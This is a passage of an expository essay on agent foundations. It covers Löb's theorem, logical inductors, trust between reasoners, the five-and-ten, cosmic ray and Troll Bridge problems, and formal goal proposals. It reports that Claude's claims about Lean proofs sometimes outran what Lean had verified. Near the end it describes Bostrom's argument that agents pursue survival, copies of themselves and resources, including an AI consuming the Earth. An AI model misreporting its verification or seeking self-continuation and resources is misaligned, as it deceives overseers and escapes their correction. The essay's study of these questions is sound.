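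The prover can also be the agent itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes an agent that has a short proof that a longer proof of L exists, and has a program that would write out the longer proof. If the longer proof is astronomically long, the agent can never finish running the program, so it can't act on L even though it knows that it could prove L.

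A reader of Fallenstein's post raised a more everyday case. An AI on a laptop proves X and writes "a proof of X exists" in a database on the hard drive. Its owner shuts down and restarts the laptop, and the AI finds the entry. It is unclear whether the entry counts as the AI's own reasoning, since the same program wrote it but in an earlier run. The reader also asked about an AI that trusts X on Saturday because it knew X on Friday, and trusted X on Friday because it knew X on Thursday. Demski and Garrabrant write that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of the environment. The same seems true of its past self, whose conclusions the agent reads from a disk.

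The agent could avoid the logical problem by storing X itself, rather than "X is provable", and treating X as an earlier line of one long proof. Burge's mathematician does something like this with the lemma she remembers from that morning. Designers could also let the AI copy lemmas from the prover's display into its own proofs. If the prover is sound, the AI will then accept only what Peano arithmetic proves.

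But the AI still can't prove that this arrangement is safe. That matters if it has to decide for itself whether to connect the prover, rewrite its own code or build a successor, because it would have to vouch for conclusions it hasn't seen yet.

### Acting on a proof of provability

Suppose an AI may take an action only after proving that the action is safe. Weaver suggests relaxing this rule so that the AI may also act if it has proved that the action is *provably* safe, or that it is provable that the action is provably safe, and so on.

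This makes the lemma on the display useful. Suppose the AI can prove that if L is true, opening a certain valve is safe. It can also prove that this implication is provable, and it knows from the display that L is provable. It therefore knows that "opening the valve is safe" is provable, so the relaxed rule allows it to open the valve without deriving L itself.

The rule is reasonable for anyone who believes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. If it proves that A is provable, then A really is provable, and so A is true. The designers rely on this belief when they choose the rule, so the AI never has to prove that the belief is correct.

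Fallenstein and Yudkowsky noticed a gap in the proposal. If the prover applies the same relaxed standard, it may display L after proving L, after proving that L is provable, or after any number of such layers. The AI can then conclude only that *some* number of layers separates it from L. It can't act on this, because each version of the relaxed rule refers to a definite number. The AI can use L if the prover displays the number next to it.

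### The endless chain of thesis advisors

Rejecting a lemma for lack of a number may be right, even though it seems perverse. Fallenstein illustrates why with a story about a young mathematician who mentions a surprising theorem. When someone asks her for the proof, she answers that she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does and never states anything without a proof. The advisor's proof is that she heard it from her own advisor, and so on up an endless chain, in a world with an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person was reliable, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

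If each person in such a chain could infer "it is true" from "my advisor proved it", the chain could support any statement, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein connects the story to PA*, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if PA* proves A, then A" for every A. PA* is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thinks one could discover this inconsistency by translating the story into a formal proof in which the mathematicians reason in PA*.

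The number on the display prevents the endless chain. If a prover accepts a lemma because it saw the lemma on another display with the number 1,584, its own display must show at least 1,585. The numbers fall at every step back up the chain, so after at most 1,585 steps we reach somebody who proved the lemma directly. Weaver's rule lets everybody use the same axioms. The chain would also have to end if every advisor used weaker axioms than her student, but then people near the top could prove much less.

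Fallenstein argues that an agent's rules of proof have to work correctly in infinite worlds, even though the real world probably doesn't have an infinite past. Ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds, so if the rules failed there, the agent could derive a contradiction by reasoning about such a world.

Weaver himself did not think counting layers was enough. An agent might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half would justify acting on A, but the rule doesn't allow the agent to do so. Or an agent might prove that every case of a general claim is provable and still be unable to prove the general claim. Peano arithmetic does this with the claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If a number doesn't encode such a proof, a finite calculation can confirm that. If it does, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything.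 So each case is provable. If Peano arithmetic could infer the general claim from this, it would prove its own consistency.

Weaver's fuller proposal calls a statement "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The agent may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and its designers let it act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A. This covers both difficult cases. To avoid paradoxes, the agent must reason about assertibility without the law that every statement is either true or false. Weaver proves that the system never declares a false statement of arithmetic assertible, provided that the original axioms are true, and the designers again have to supply the trust in those axioms.

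The problem becomes harder when an agent wants to build a successor that will act on its own and may begin an endless line of further successors. The number of layers would have to fall with each generation, so it would eventually reach zero. Weaver avoids this by using a sequence of constants that have no definite value, each less than the one before. He calls the approach nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as usually stated, has a standard solution.

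### The logical obstacle and the physical one

Löb's theorem would be a problem even on perfect hardware. Weaver's agent knows for certain that the prover reasons correctly, but still can't use the prover's results because it can't prove the step from "L is provable" to L.

The hardware premise comes in earlier, when the AI concludes from a display that L is provable. It can rely on the display only if the prover's circuits, the screen and the AI's own camera all worked correctly. Even if we set Löb's theorem aside and let the AI accept every lemma on the display, it still has to ask how often the display is wrong.

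With a full printout of the proof, the AI could go through every line and derive L for itself. That would remove the logical obstacle but not the physical one. Fallenstein's readers saw the same difficulty with memory. One asked what would stop somebody from building an AI with "2 + 2 = 5 is true" already in its memory. The AI might even remember having gone through a proof, but checking the remembered steps would take as much work as redoing the calculation.

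A fault can also produce a finite version of the endless chain. Suppose a flipped bit changes a database entry from "no proof of X" to "proof of X found", and every later run of the program trusts the entry. The chain of trust then ends in a memory cell instead of a proof. The number of layers doesn't protect against this, because it is stored in memory too.

### Whether a small chance of error dissolves the problem

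Any real prover has some chance of error, however tiny, and another reader thought this would ruin both the argument from Löb's theorem and Weaver's solution.

Fallenstein agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities for such inferences, but said nobody yet understood how to reason probabilistically about logical statements. The problems might disappear, but Fallenstein saw no reason to be very confident of that. Fallenstein added that an AI would probably use ordinary logic to reason about another AI's source code, even if it needed probabilities for the hardware premise, that is, to connect its results to the real world, where the other AI runs on an imperfect processor.

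The reader answered that the AI could at least attach a probability to each lemma it takes from somebody else. Longer chains of trust would then be weaker, and someone would occasionally ask to see the proof. This deals with the problem of the thesis advisors. As in Hume's regress, if each link has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that all the links are sound shrinks towards zero as the chain grows, so an endless chain gives no support. The falling probability plays the same role as Weaver's falling number.

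However, it doesn't explain why the AI should trust a working link. A 1% discount for hardware faults makes sense only if the AI already thinks that lemmas from a working prover are nearly always true, and Löb's theorem kept it from proving that.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer another way to justify that step. In *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof. Shortly before, Paul Christiano had found a way for a theory to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky, who presented Christiano's result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), warned that it did not resolve the obstacle. Doing so would first require a version a computer could run and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it.

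### A logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs

The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, and a computer can in principle run one. It revises its probabilities in steps, called days, as it receives a growing list of proved sentences. An inductor whose list comes from Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the axioms are consistent, but it learns to trust them. If they are consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Its probability that no contradiction has a proof of any length stays below 1 even in the limit.

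An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on this test, but it might keep trusting an inconsistent theory for a very long time. An inductor learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before it could find the contradictions, if an efficient program can list those theories.

The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's own later beliefs. Roughly, for a statement φ and a probability p,

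P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Even if the inductor now gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ, conditional on that probability later exceeding 95%, will be at least about 95%. For example, if it gives a 20% chance that its probability for φ will later exceed 95%, it must now give a probability of at least about 19% to this happening *and* φ being true. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero over time. The theorem applies to sequences of statements that an efficient program can generate, and it doesn't specify how long the inductor needs to learn any particular pattern.

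Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor only gives a high probability to its later beliefs being correct and doesn't prove that they will be. Self-reference could still cause trouble. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Supposing the later probability will be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability of zero, not 0.5. The rough formula would therefore be wrong about such sentences if it were treated as exact.

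Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a gradual one. They use a quantity that is 0 when the later probability is at or below p, rises steadily just above p, and then stays at 1. The precise theorem compares two expected values:

E_now(truth of φ × indicator) ≳ p × E_now(indicator),

where the truth of φ counts as 1 or 0 and the indicator is the gradual quantity. If someone asks the inductor about the paradoxical φ on the supposition that its later probability is *exactly* 0.5, it will answer that φ is very unlikely. If the supposition is only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it will answer roughly 0.5. It can therefore trust its future self in general and still disagree with it about a paradox.

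In the theorem, P_later is a mathematical object, defined as the output of the inductor's algorithm on a later day. The theorem justifies trusting the numbers that a particular computer will hold in its memory on that day only if the inductor assumes that the computer will run the algorithm correctly until then.

An agent could allow for faults separately. Suppose its records say that its probability for φ is 95%, but it thinks there is a 1% chance that a fault produced this entry. If a fault did produce it, the agent would return to an earlier estimate of 10%. It should then be about 94% sure of φ (0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 10%). The theorem doesn't supply the 1%, so that figure has to come from evidence about the hardware.

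### Trust between two inductors

The self-trust theorem applies to a single logical inductor at two different times. Working out when people can trust an AI requires a result about two different reasoners, one of which may know much more than the other.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) summarises philosophers' findings on when it is rational to defer to an expert. Under standard conditions, an agent would adopt an expert's probabilities on learning them if and only if she is willing to let the expert make her decisions. Kevin Dorst and colleagues extended this in 2021 to a weaker condition called total trust. An agent totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity, learning that the expert's estimate is at least some number would bring her own estimate to at least that number. This condition has nearly the same form as the self-trust theorem, with an expert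 in place of the future self. These results assume that the agent and the expert want the same things, and the 2025 paper shows that the equivalences no longer hold when their goals differ.

Another approach defines trust in terms of decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) count one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They sketch proofs that certain agents trust their later selves in this sense, but acknowledge that the first proofs achieve little. One concerns an agent that chooses all its actions in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. Another depends on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They also don't consider hardware, on the grounds that its details don't matter as long as it runs the software faithfully.

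In 2026 Abram Demski and Anson Berns began extending the work on total trust to logical inductors. They model human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and an AI that improves over time as another, and ask when the first can justifiably trust the second. They have tested proposed designs against a criterion for trustworthiness, with Berns concentrating on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

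These results are not yet safe to rely on. Demski and Berns produced them over about two months, mostly in conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which they asked to verify everything in the proof assistant Lean. When Demski released the notes, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He had questioned the AI about them and worked through the arguments in ordinary mathematical language, and had several times found big gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. He also listed known weaknesses of the model, including a naive treatment of decisions and no allowance for self-fulfilling prophecies.

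Demski is in a similar position to the AI in front of the prover's display. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for him, because he is willing to believe that what Lean verifies is true. But he still has to find out whether Lean verified the statement Claude described to him.

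## Decisions by an agent that may be malfunctioning

An agent normally chooses by working out what would happen if it took each available action and taking the best one. This is harder for an agent that knows its own program. The program and its inputs determine which action the agent will take, so considering any other action means reasoning about a logically impossible case. The agent could try to avoid this by treating the other actions as results of hardware faults, since a machine doesn't always do what its program prescribes. However, it may then reject a good action because it associates that action with being broken.

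### The five-and-ten problem

To illustrate the difficulty, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10 bill.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by its expected result conditional on the agent taking it. If the agent knows that it won't take the ten, the probability of that action is zero, and the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

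An agent can avoid this division by looking for proofs instead. For example, its program could search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. A possible problem with this seemingly safe program is the statement S, "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

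1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the five.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets 5.
4. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.

The agent can prove all this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thought won't correct the mistake, because taking the five makes S true.

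Logical inductors can have the same problem. An inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market of simulated traders that bet on sentences, so a trader with more money has more influence on them. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the ten would pay badly. These bets keep the inductor's estimate for the ten low, so the agent doesn't take it. The bets are conditional on taking the ten, so they are then void, and the trader loses no money and can make the same bets next time.

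### The cosmic ray problem

An agent that allows for hardware faults no longer has to divide by zero. But if it is nearly sure that it won't take an action, a fault may be the most likely cause of that action.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015, first issued as a technical report in 2014) may contain the first statement of this problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. The agent reasons that if it takes the best action, the rays must have damaged it, and it would then pay a lot to have itself reset. It may therefore rate the best action below the poor one. Demski and Garrabrant give a version with two paths, citing a 2017 post by Rob Bensinger. In their version, you nearly always go left, and only a cosmic ray could make you go right, but then you would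 be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They add that if this reasoning is itself why you always go left, something has gone wrong.

Suppose that going left is worth 0, going right is worth 10 to a sound agent, and going right because of a fault is worth −100. Let f be the fault's share of the total probability that the agent goes right. The expected value of going right, conditional on doing so, is

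10(1 − f) − 100f = 10 − 110f.

This is negative if f is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The agent then goes left, even though it would get 10 by going right if it were sound.

The share depends on the agent's expectations about itself as well as on its hardware. The table assumes that a fault sends the agent right once in a billion times.

| Chance that it goes right without a fault | Fault's share of going right | Expected value of going right |
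|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | almost 0% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 8.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.1% | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 50% | −45 |
| 0 | 100% | −100 |

Making hardware faults a thousand times rarer wouldn't solve this problem. If an agent was sure it would never turn right on purpose, it would still assign a 100% probability to a fault being the cause if it did turn right.

The belief is also self-fulfilling. An agent that expects to go left finds going right unattractive and goes left, while one that expects to go right finds it attractive and goes right. Neither has made an error in its probabilities. People may have equally absurd thoughts about actions they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the ten and thinks she would have to be blind to take the five. Her thought does no harm, because the five is the worse choice anyway.

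### Troll Bridge

In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can start with the better expectation. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a case in which a proof forces the agent to adopt the worse one. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, an outcome worth −10. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent.

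The agent looks for proofs about the outcome of each action and takes the action with the best proven outcome. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves B, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's program lets it cross only if it has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves that crossing gives two different results. It also proves that the agent crosses, because it can check what the program does. So it is inconsistent.
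4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent finds this proof, sees that the stream gives 0, and stays off the bridge.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, since he thinks it should be unsure. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and so can't show that the bridge is safe. A reader replied that the reasoning sounds sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, so the bridge blows up.

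Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she should not make the move. Demski later conceded that this reasoning can be sensible if she has independent evidence that such moves are bad. It is circular if the move looks bad only because she assumes she would play badly after making it. He also conceded that the reasoning in the logical version of Troll Bridge might be the sensible kind.

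Demski's stronger case is an agent that uses probabilities and can take risks. It follows what he calls a chicken rule, which makes it immediately take any action it gives zero probability. Designers add such rules to block the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, because a consistent agent with this rule can't prove that it won't take a given action. In this case, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

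Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing gives −10. It expects 0 from the stream, so it would never cross on the basis of its estimates. If it does cross, the chicken rule must be the reason, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The size of the loss hardly matters, since the agent would give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid losing even 0.000001.

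This version assumes a logically omniscient agent. Demski thinks a limited agent would have the same problem if it accepted the proofs it found and eventually found this one. The usual form of Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, so the argument for a limited agent needs a bounded version of the theorem, like Critch's.

### A troll that punishes hardware faults

Now suppose the agent's logic is sound, and the troll blows up the bridge only if a hardware fault makes the agent cross.

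Demski's argument, in which an agent sometimes acts at random and a troll punishes it for crossing at random, can be adapted to this case, because a fault that flips the agent's decision has the same effect as a random step. If the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, its program will choose the stream. Only a fault could then make it cross, and the troll punishes faults, so crossing would give −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing gives −10. Here the agent's estimate is even accurate, because it now crosses only when its hardware fails.

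An agent that learns from experience, without proving anything about its own program, can do better. If one in a million of its crossings is due to a fault, crossing is worth 10 − 20 × 0.000001, or 9.99998 on average. It should avoid the bridge only if faults cause more than half of its crossings. If it starts out crossing, it will keep getting good results.

The two kinds of unsoundness also call for different evidence. The consistency of Peano arithmetic doesn't change between crossings, so in the logical version one safe crossing would show an onlooker who trusted the troll that it is consistent. A machine that worked today may fail tomorrow, so a safe crossing is only one more data point about its fault rate. The agent can reduce that rate by comparing its decision with that of a machine of a different design, but a second machine wouldn't help if both used the same inconsistent axioms.

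### Forcing the agent to explore

One remedy is to make the agent take every action with at least a small probability ε, so that it learns what happens. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration. In the two-path example, if the agent goes right at random 1% of the time, the fault causes only about one in ten million of the cases in which it goes right, and the expected value returns to almost exactly 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to make it take a different action from the one it predicts whenever it is too sure of its prediction.

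Garrabrant reports that a logical-inductor agent exploring this way learns to take the ten nearly all the time. But he points out that if an agent makes many decisions, its exploration may eventually lead to disaster. What it learns from exploring may also mislead it, because an action can have different effects when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. She might get away with a random theft that nobody could predict, but if stealing were her policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire her.

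Exploration fails on Troll Bridge because the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. Demski says a logical-inductor agent might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the Löbian proof and never choose to cross again. He omits the proof of this claim, so it is less secure than his results about the simpler agents.

*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* tries to get the benefit of exploration without random actions. It observes that an agent's false belief about the ten is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimate becomes correct as soon as it gives any probability to taking the ten. The proposed agent provably takes the ten. It consults an idealised source of probabilities, which must be the limit of sources that give every action a nonzero probability.

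The post's author later found that this can fail when decisions come in sequence. Suppose one part of the agent can take 0 or pass control to a second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second part may settle for 1/2 because it thinks that if it chose 1, the first part would have taken 0. That would never actually happen, but the two unlikely choices occur together in the nearby cases that define the limit. Hardware faults could cause a similar failure if the nearby cases included more broken agents than sound ones.

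### Treating the action as an intervention

Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by its effects and doesn't treat the action as evidence about what caused it. The agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into its action, sets the action, and follows the effects forward. Because a cosmic ray would be a cause of going right rather than an effect, the agent keeps its ordinary estimate of the fault rate when it evaluates going right. With a rate of one in a billion, going right is worth almost exactly 10, whatever the agent expects to do. In the Troll Bridge problem, such an agent would not treat crossing as evidence that its logic was inconsistent.

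Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains many transistors but no single "action" to separate from its causes. In their example, an agent might overheat, and its actions need different amounts of computation. If the agent treats its action as a single point in the graph, it leaves out the physical process that makes one choice more dangerous to its circuits than another. The model removes the misleading evidence about faults, but it may also remove real information about how a decision could cause a fault.

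*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) raises a different objection. It claims that if an agent's expectations about what an action would cause differ from its expectations conditional on the action, someone can sell the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose. The paper concludes that the conditional expectations are the right ones, but still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning".

### Choosing a program in advance

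Another approach is to evaluate the agent's whole policy before it acts, as the updateless student did with her calculator. One version of the cosmic ray problem shows how this helps. An agent can take $1 or $100, a ray flips her choice with probability p, and if she learns that this has happened she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she expects to take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, which makes it worth −$900. But she can instead compare what she would get on average by *trying* to take each amount:

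- Trying to take $100 gives 100(1 − p) + (1 − 1,000)p = 100 − 1,099p.
- Trying to take $1 gives 1(1 − p) + (100 − 1,000)p = 1 − 901p.

Trying to take the $100 is better whenever p is less than one half. This calculation fully accounts for possible faults but doesn't treat the choice as evidence of a fault.

It assumes that the ray strikes after she has decided. A commenter on *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, a post about a computer that reasons about the world it is part of, made the general point that either we define an action as the result of an undisturbed calculation, or the agent is mistaken about its own nature. If a fault can corrupt the comparison itself, the agent may try to take the wrong amount.

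The comparison is also easier for an engineer, who can consider two programs and install the better one. An agent that already knows its program has only one to consider, and when it asks what would happen if that program did something else, it faces the five-and-ten problem again. Demski and Garrabrant add that a policy fixed in advance works only if the earlier self could foresee every possibility. Garrabrant notes that nobody knows how to combine this approach with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor, unlike a standard Bayesian reasoner, has no fixed set of initial beliefs to return to.

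### Doing without impossible cases

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes alternatives to reasoning about a known program giving an output that it doesn't give. Under what she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and the agent considers several possibilities only because it doesn't yet know what it will do. This view suits an agent that is still undecided. But an agent that becomes nearly sure of its choice too early still needs to estimate the result of the other action, and that estimate may again mostly reflect cases in which the agent malfunctions.

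Her other proposal is that if the agent had acted differently, its source code would have been different. This removes the contradiction, since a different program can give a different output. But if the agent has just read its code from its own memory, then to consider another action it must suppose that its builders wrote a different program or that it misread the one they wrote. If it thinks a misreading is more likely, it is again imagining that its hardware is broken.

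## What a purely logical goal commits an agent to

An agent that chooses between banknotes or decides whether to cross a bridge wants some payoff in the world, and logic matters to it only as a means. An agent could also have a goal about logic itself. Suppose someone builds a machine to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about a mathematical function that would reveal a lot about how the primes are distributed. The machine's goal could be any of these:

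- The hypothesis is true.
- The machine knows whether the hypothesis is true, or has stored the correct answer somewhere.
- A certain number is as high as possible, where a mathematical definition fixes the number and its value depends on what the machine's program outputs.

These three goals are easy to confuse but lead to very different behaviour. The goal of knowing isn't purely logical, because knowledge has to be stored in something physical. The other two are only about mathematical objects.

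### Wanting a proposition to be true

No action can make the Riemann hypothesis true or false, so a machine whose only goal was for it to be true would have no reason to prefer one action over another. It wouldn't even have a reason to look for a proof, since finding one wouldn't make the hypothesis any truer. Its behavior would depend on how its designers had programmed it to choose between equally good options.

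Some propositions, however, depend on the agent. Whether a program outputs 1 is a logical fact, but if the program is the agent's own, the agent's decision determines that fact. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov considers programs that take no input, so their code alone determines their output, and asks how an agent could influence that output.

His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers an agent two boxes. One always contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on the same questions, had written the problem as a program called world(), which runs the agent's program, agent(), once to fill the box and once to make the choice. world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() outputs 1, for one box, and 1,000 if it outputs 2, for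 both.

Anyone could paste the code of agent() into world() at both places. The result would be one long calculation with only one possible answer, and no part of it would be an adjustable input. But the agent doesn't know the answer when it starts, and it can prove this statement:

If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

Nesov calls this a moral argument because proving it justifies an action. The agent outputs 1, and its decision determines that world() returns 1,000,000.

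The agent has to find such dependences for itself. In another version of the problem, the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which gives the same output as agent() but may not resemble it. An agent that looked only for its own code would think it controlled the choice but not the prediction, so it would take both boxes and get $1,000. If the agent instead proves that the two programs have the same output, it can see that its decision determines both the choice and the prediction. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent may influence the result from anywhere in the calculation.

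Half of every moral argument is about an action the agent won't take, so the five-and-ten problem can arise here too. Nesov explains in a sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, that the agent has to stop proving things and act before it can prove what it will do.

If a consistent agent already knows the result and still has time to think, it also can't prove that any action would lead to a different one. Suppose it has proved that the result is 1,000, and then proves that a certain action would lead to 500. Taking the action would then make the result both 1,000 and 500. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can also prove that the action would lead to 100,000. It takes the action to get 100,000, and the result is then both 1,000 and 500, which is impossible.

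Nesov extends the theory from programs to anything that axioms can define. He concludes that in principle nothing is exempt from ambient control, but that some definitions are constant for a given agent, because all of its actions lead to the same outcome. The Riemann hypothesis is presumably constant for every agent. But an agent may not be able to tell whether a definition is constant for it. A proposition like "this program eventually halts" could depend on a copy of the agent hidden deep in the program, and an agent that wanted the proposition to be true would have to look for that copy.

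### Whether this is control

It may seem wrong to call this control. Whether a person has an even number of eyes open depends on what she does with her eyelids, but most people would say that she controls her eyelids, not a fact about even numbers. If a lamp lit up whenever the number was even, they would say that she controlled the lamp. Defenders of ambient control can reply that decision theory needs the word "control" only to describe what depends on a choice, whether that is a lamp or a number.

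This reply implies that control is very common. *Ambient Control of the Arithmetical Hierarchy* describes an agent that seems to control digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs halt. The agent is itself one of these programs, so its decision affects the digits. The digits in turn affect the answers to harder questions about programs that can look them up, and the same pattern repeats at each higher level. Countless abstractions therefore depend on every trivial decision, but this dependence gives an agent no reason to care about any particular abstraction unless its goal is specifically about that one.

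Even when an agent runs on hardware, the value of world() depends on the output of agent() as a mathematical object. If a stray particle flips the stored decision and the machine announces "both boxes", agent() still equals 1 and world() still equals 1,000,000. A faster machine would reach the same output sooner, and switching the machine off wouldn't change the output. An agent that cared only about the value of world() would therefore have no reason to protect its circuits or acquire better ones. A player who wants actual dollars does have a reason, because her winnings depend on what her machine does.

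### Goals written as mathematical definitions

Some researchers have tried to write down a number that an AI could safely try to maximize. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an early attempt. Indirect normativity means describing a process for working out what is valuable and giving the AI the values it produces.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains the proposal. Someone writes a mathematical model of one person's brain and specifies an environment in which that person could spend centuries thinking about what is good. U is defined as the utility function the person would come up with, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how good it is. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the definition already fixes U, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" fixes a number that is far too hard to calculate exactly. The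 hope is that the AI could estimate U well enough to act on it.

A comment on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a post about the same idea, describes the simulated people as living inside the AI's goal definition, where their decisions determine the AI's values. Another commenter asks whether anything would change if these people evaluated the utility function themselves and returned a single number. The goal would then have the form of Nesov's constant program, a calculation that takes no inputs and whose result the AI tries to make high. The AI's actions could affect the result only if the calculation included a description of the world the AI acts in. That description can include the AI's machine and its faults, so hardware matters to this goal in a way it didn't to the value of world().

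Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the precision hides ethical choices in technical ones. For example, a modeller has to decide whether the simulated person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to suffer may also be part of why they care about others. The modeller also has to decide how long to run the simulation, which nobody has strong intuitions about. These are good reasons to doubt that U is the right number to maximise, though U could still be well defined.

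A later proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), replaces the brain model with real events. Someone stores a question as data and later stores an answer. The AI's goal refers to the answer that would have come back if the question had been different. Leake and Persson write this out mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

The hard part is defining "a different question" inside a formula. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that splits a world into the stored question and everything else. One can then replace that question with another and extract the answer in the same way. In most other worlds the function would return garbage. The hope is that it works often enough for the good cases to outweigh the noise.

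Orthogonal, the research organisation behind the proposal, wants to combine such a goal with an AI that takes a formal goal and returns actions that pursue it in the worlds we probably inhabit. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a defender of the plan explains why it refers to data. An AI meant to maximise diamonds would need a definition of "diamond" that still worked if physics turned out to be different from what we think. A piece of data causally connected to a person is an easier target, but it gives that person the power to decide what the AI does.

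The worlds in these formulas are mathematical objects, so the goals are purely logical in form. But an AI that pursued one of them would have to do a lot in the physical world. It would have to find out which world it was in and what the person would have decided or answered, and working out the person's response may take an enormous calculation. Whatever its goal, the AI would therefore need to know logical facts as a means to achieving it, and mistakes about those facts would lead it astray.

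### Why knowing takes resources

Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. He uses it to illustrate his view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

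Bostrom also argues that some means are useful for so many goals that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future can do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. If the agent is software, an exact copy on another computer could carry on the work, so the agent need not protect the computer it runs on. It's more important that the copy has the same goal.

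This applies to the pi machine because each further digit takes time, energy and storage, and there is always another digit. The Riemann machine could in principle finish if a proof or disproof exists, because it needs only one.

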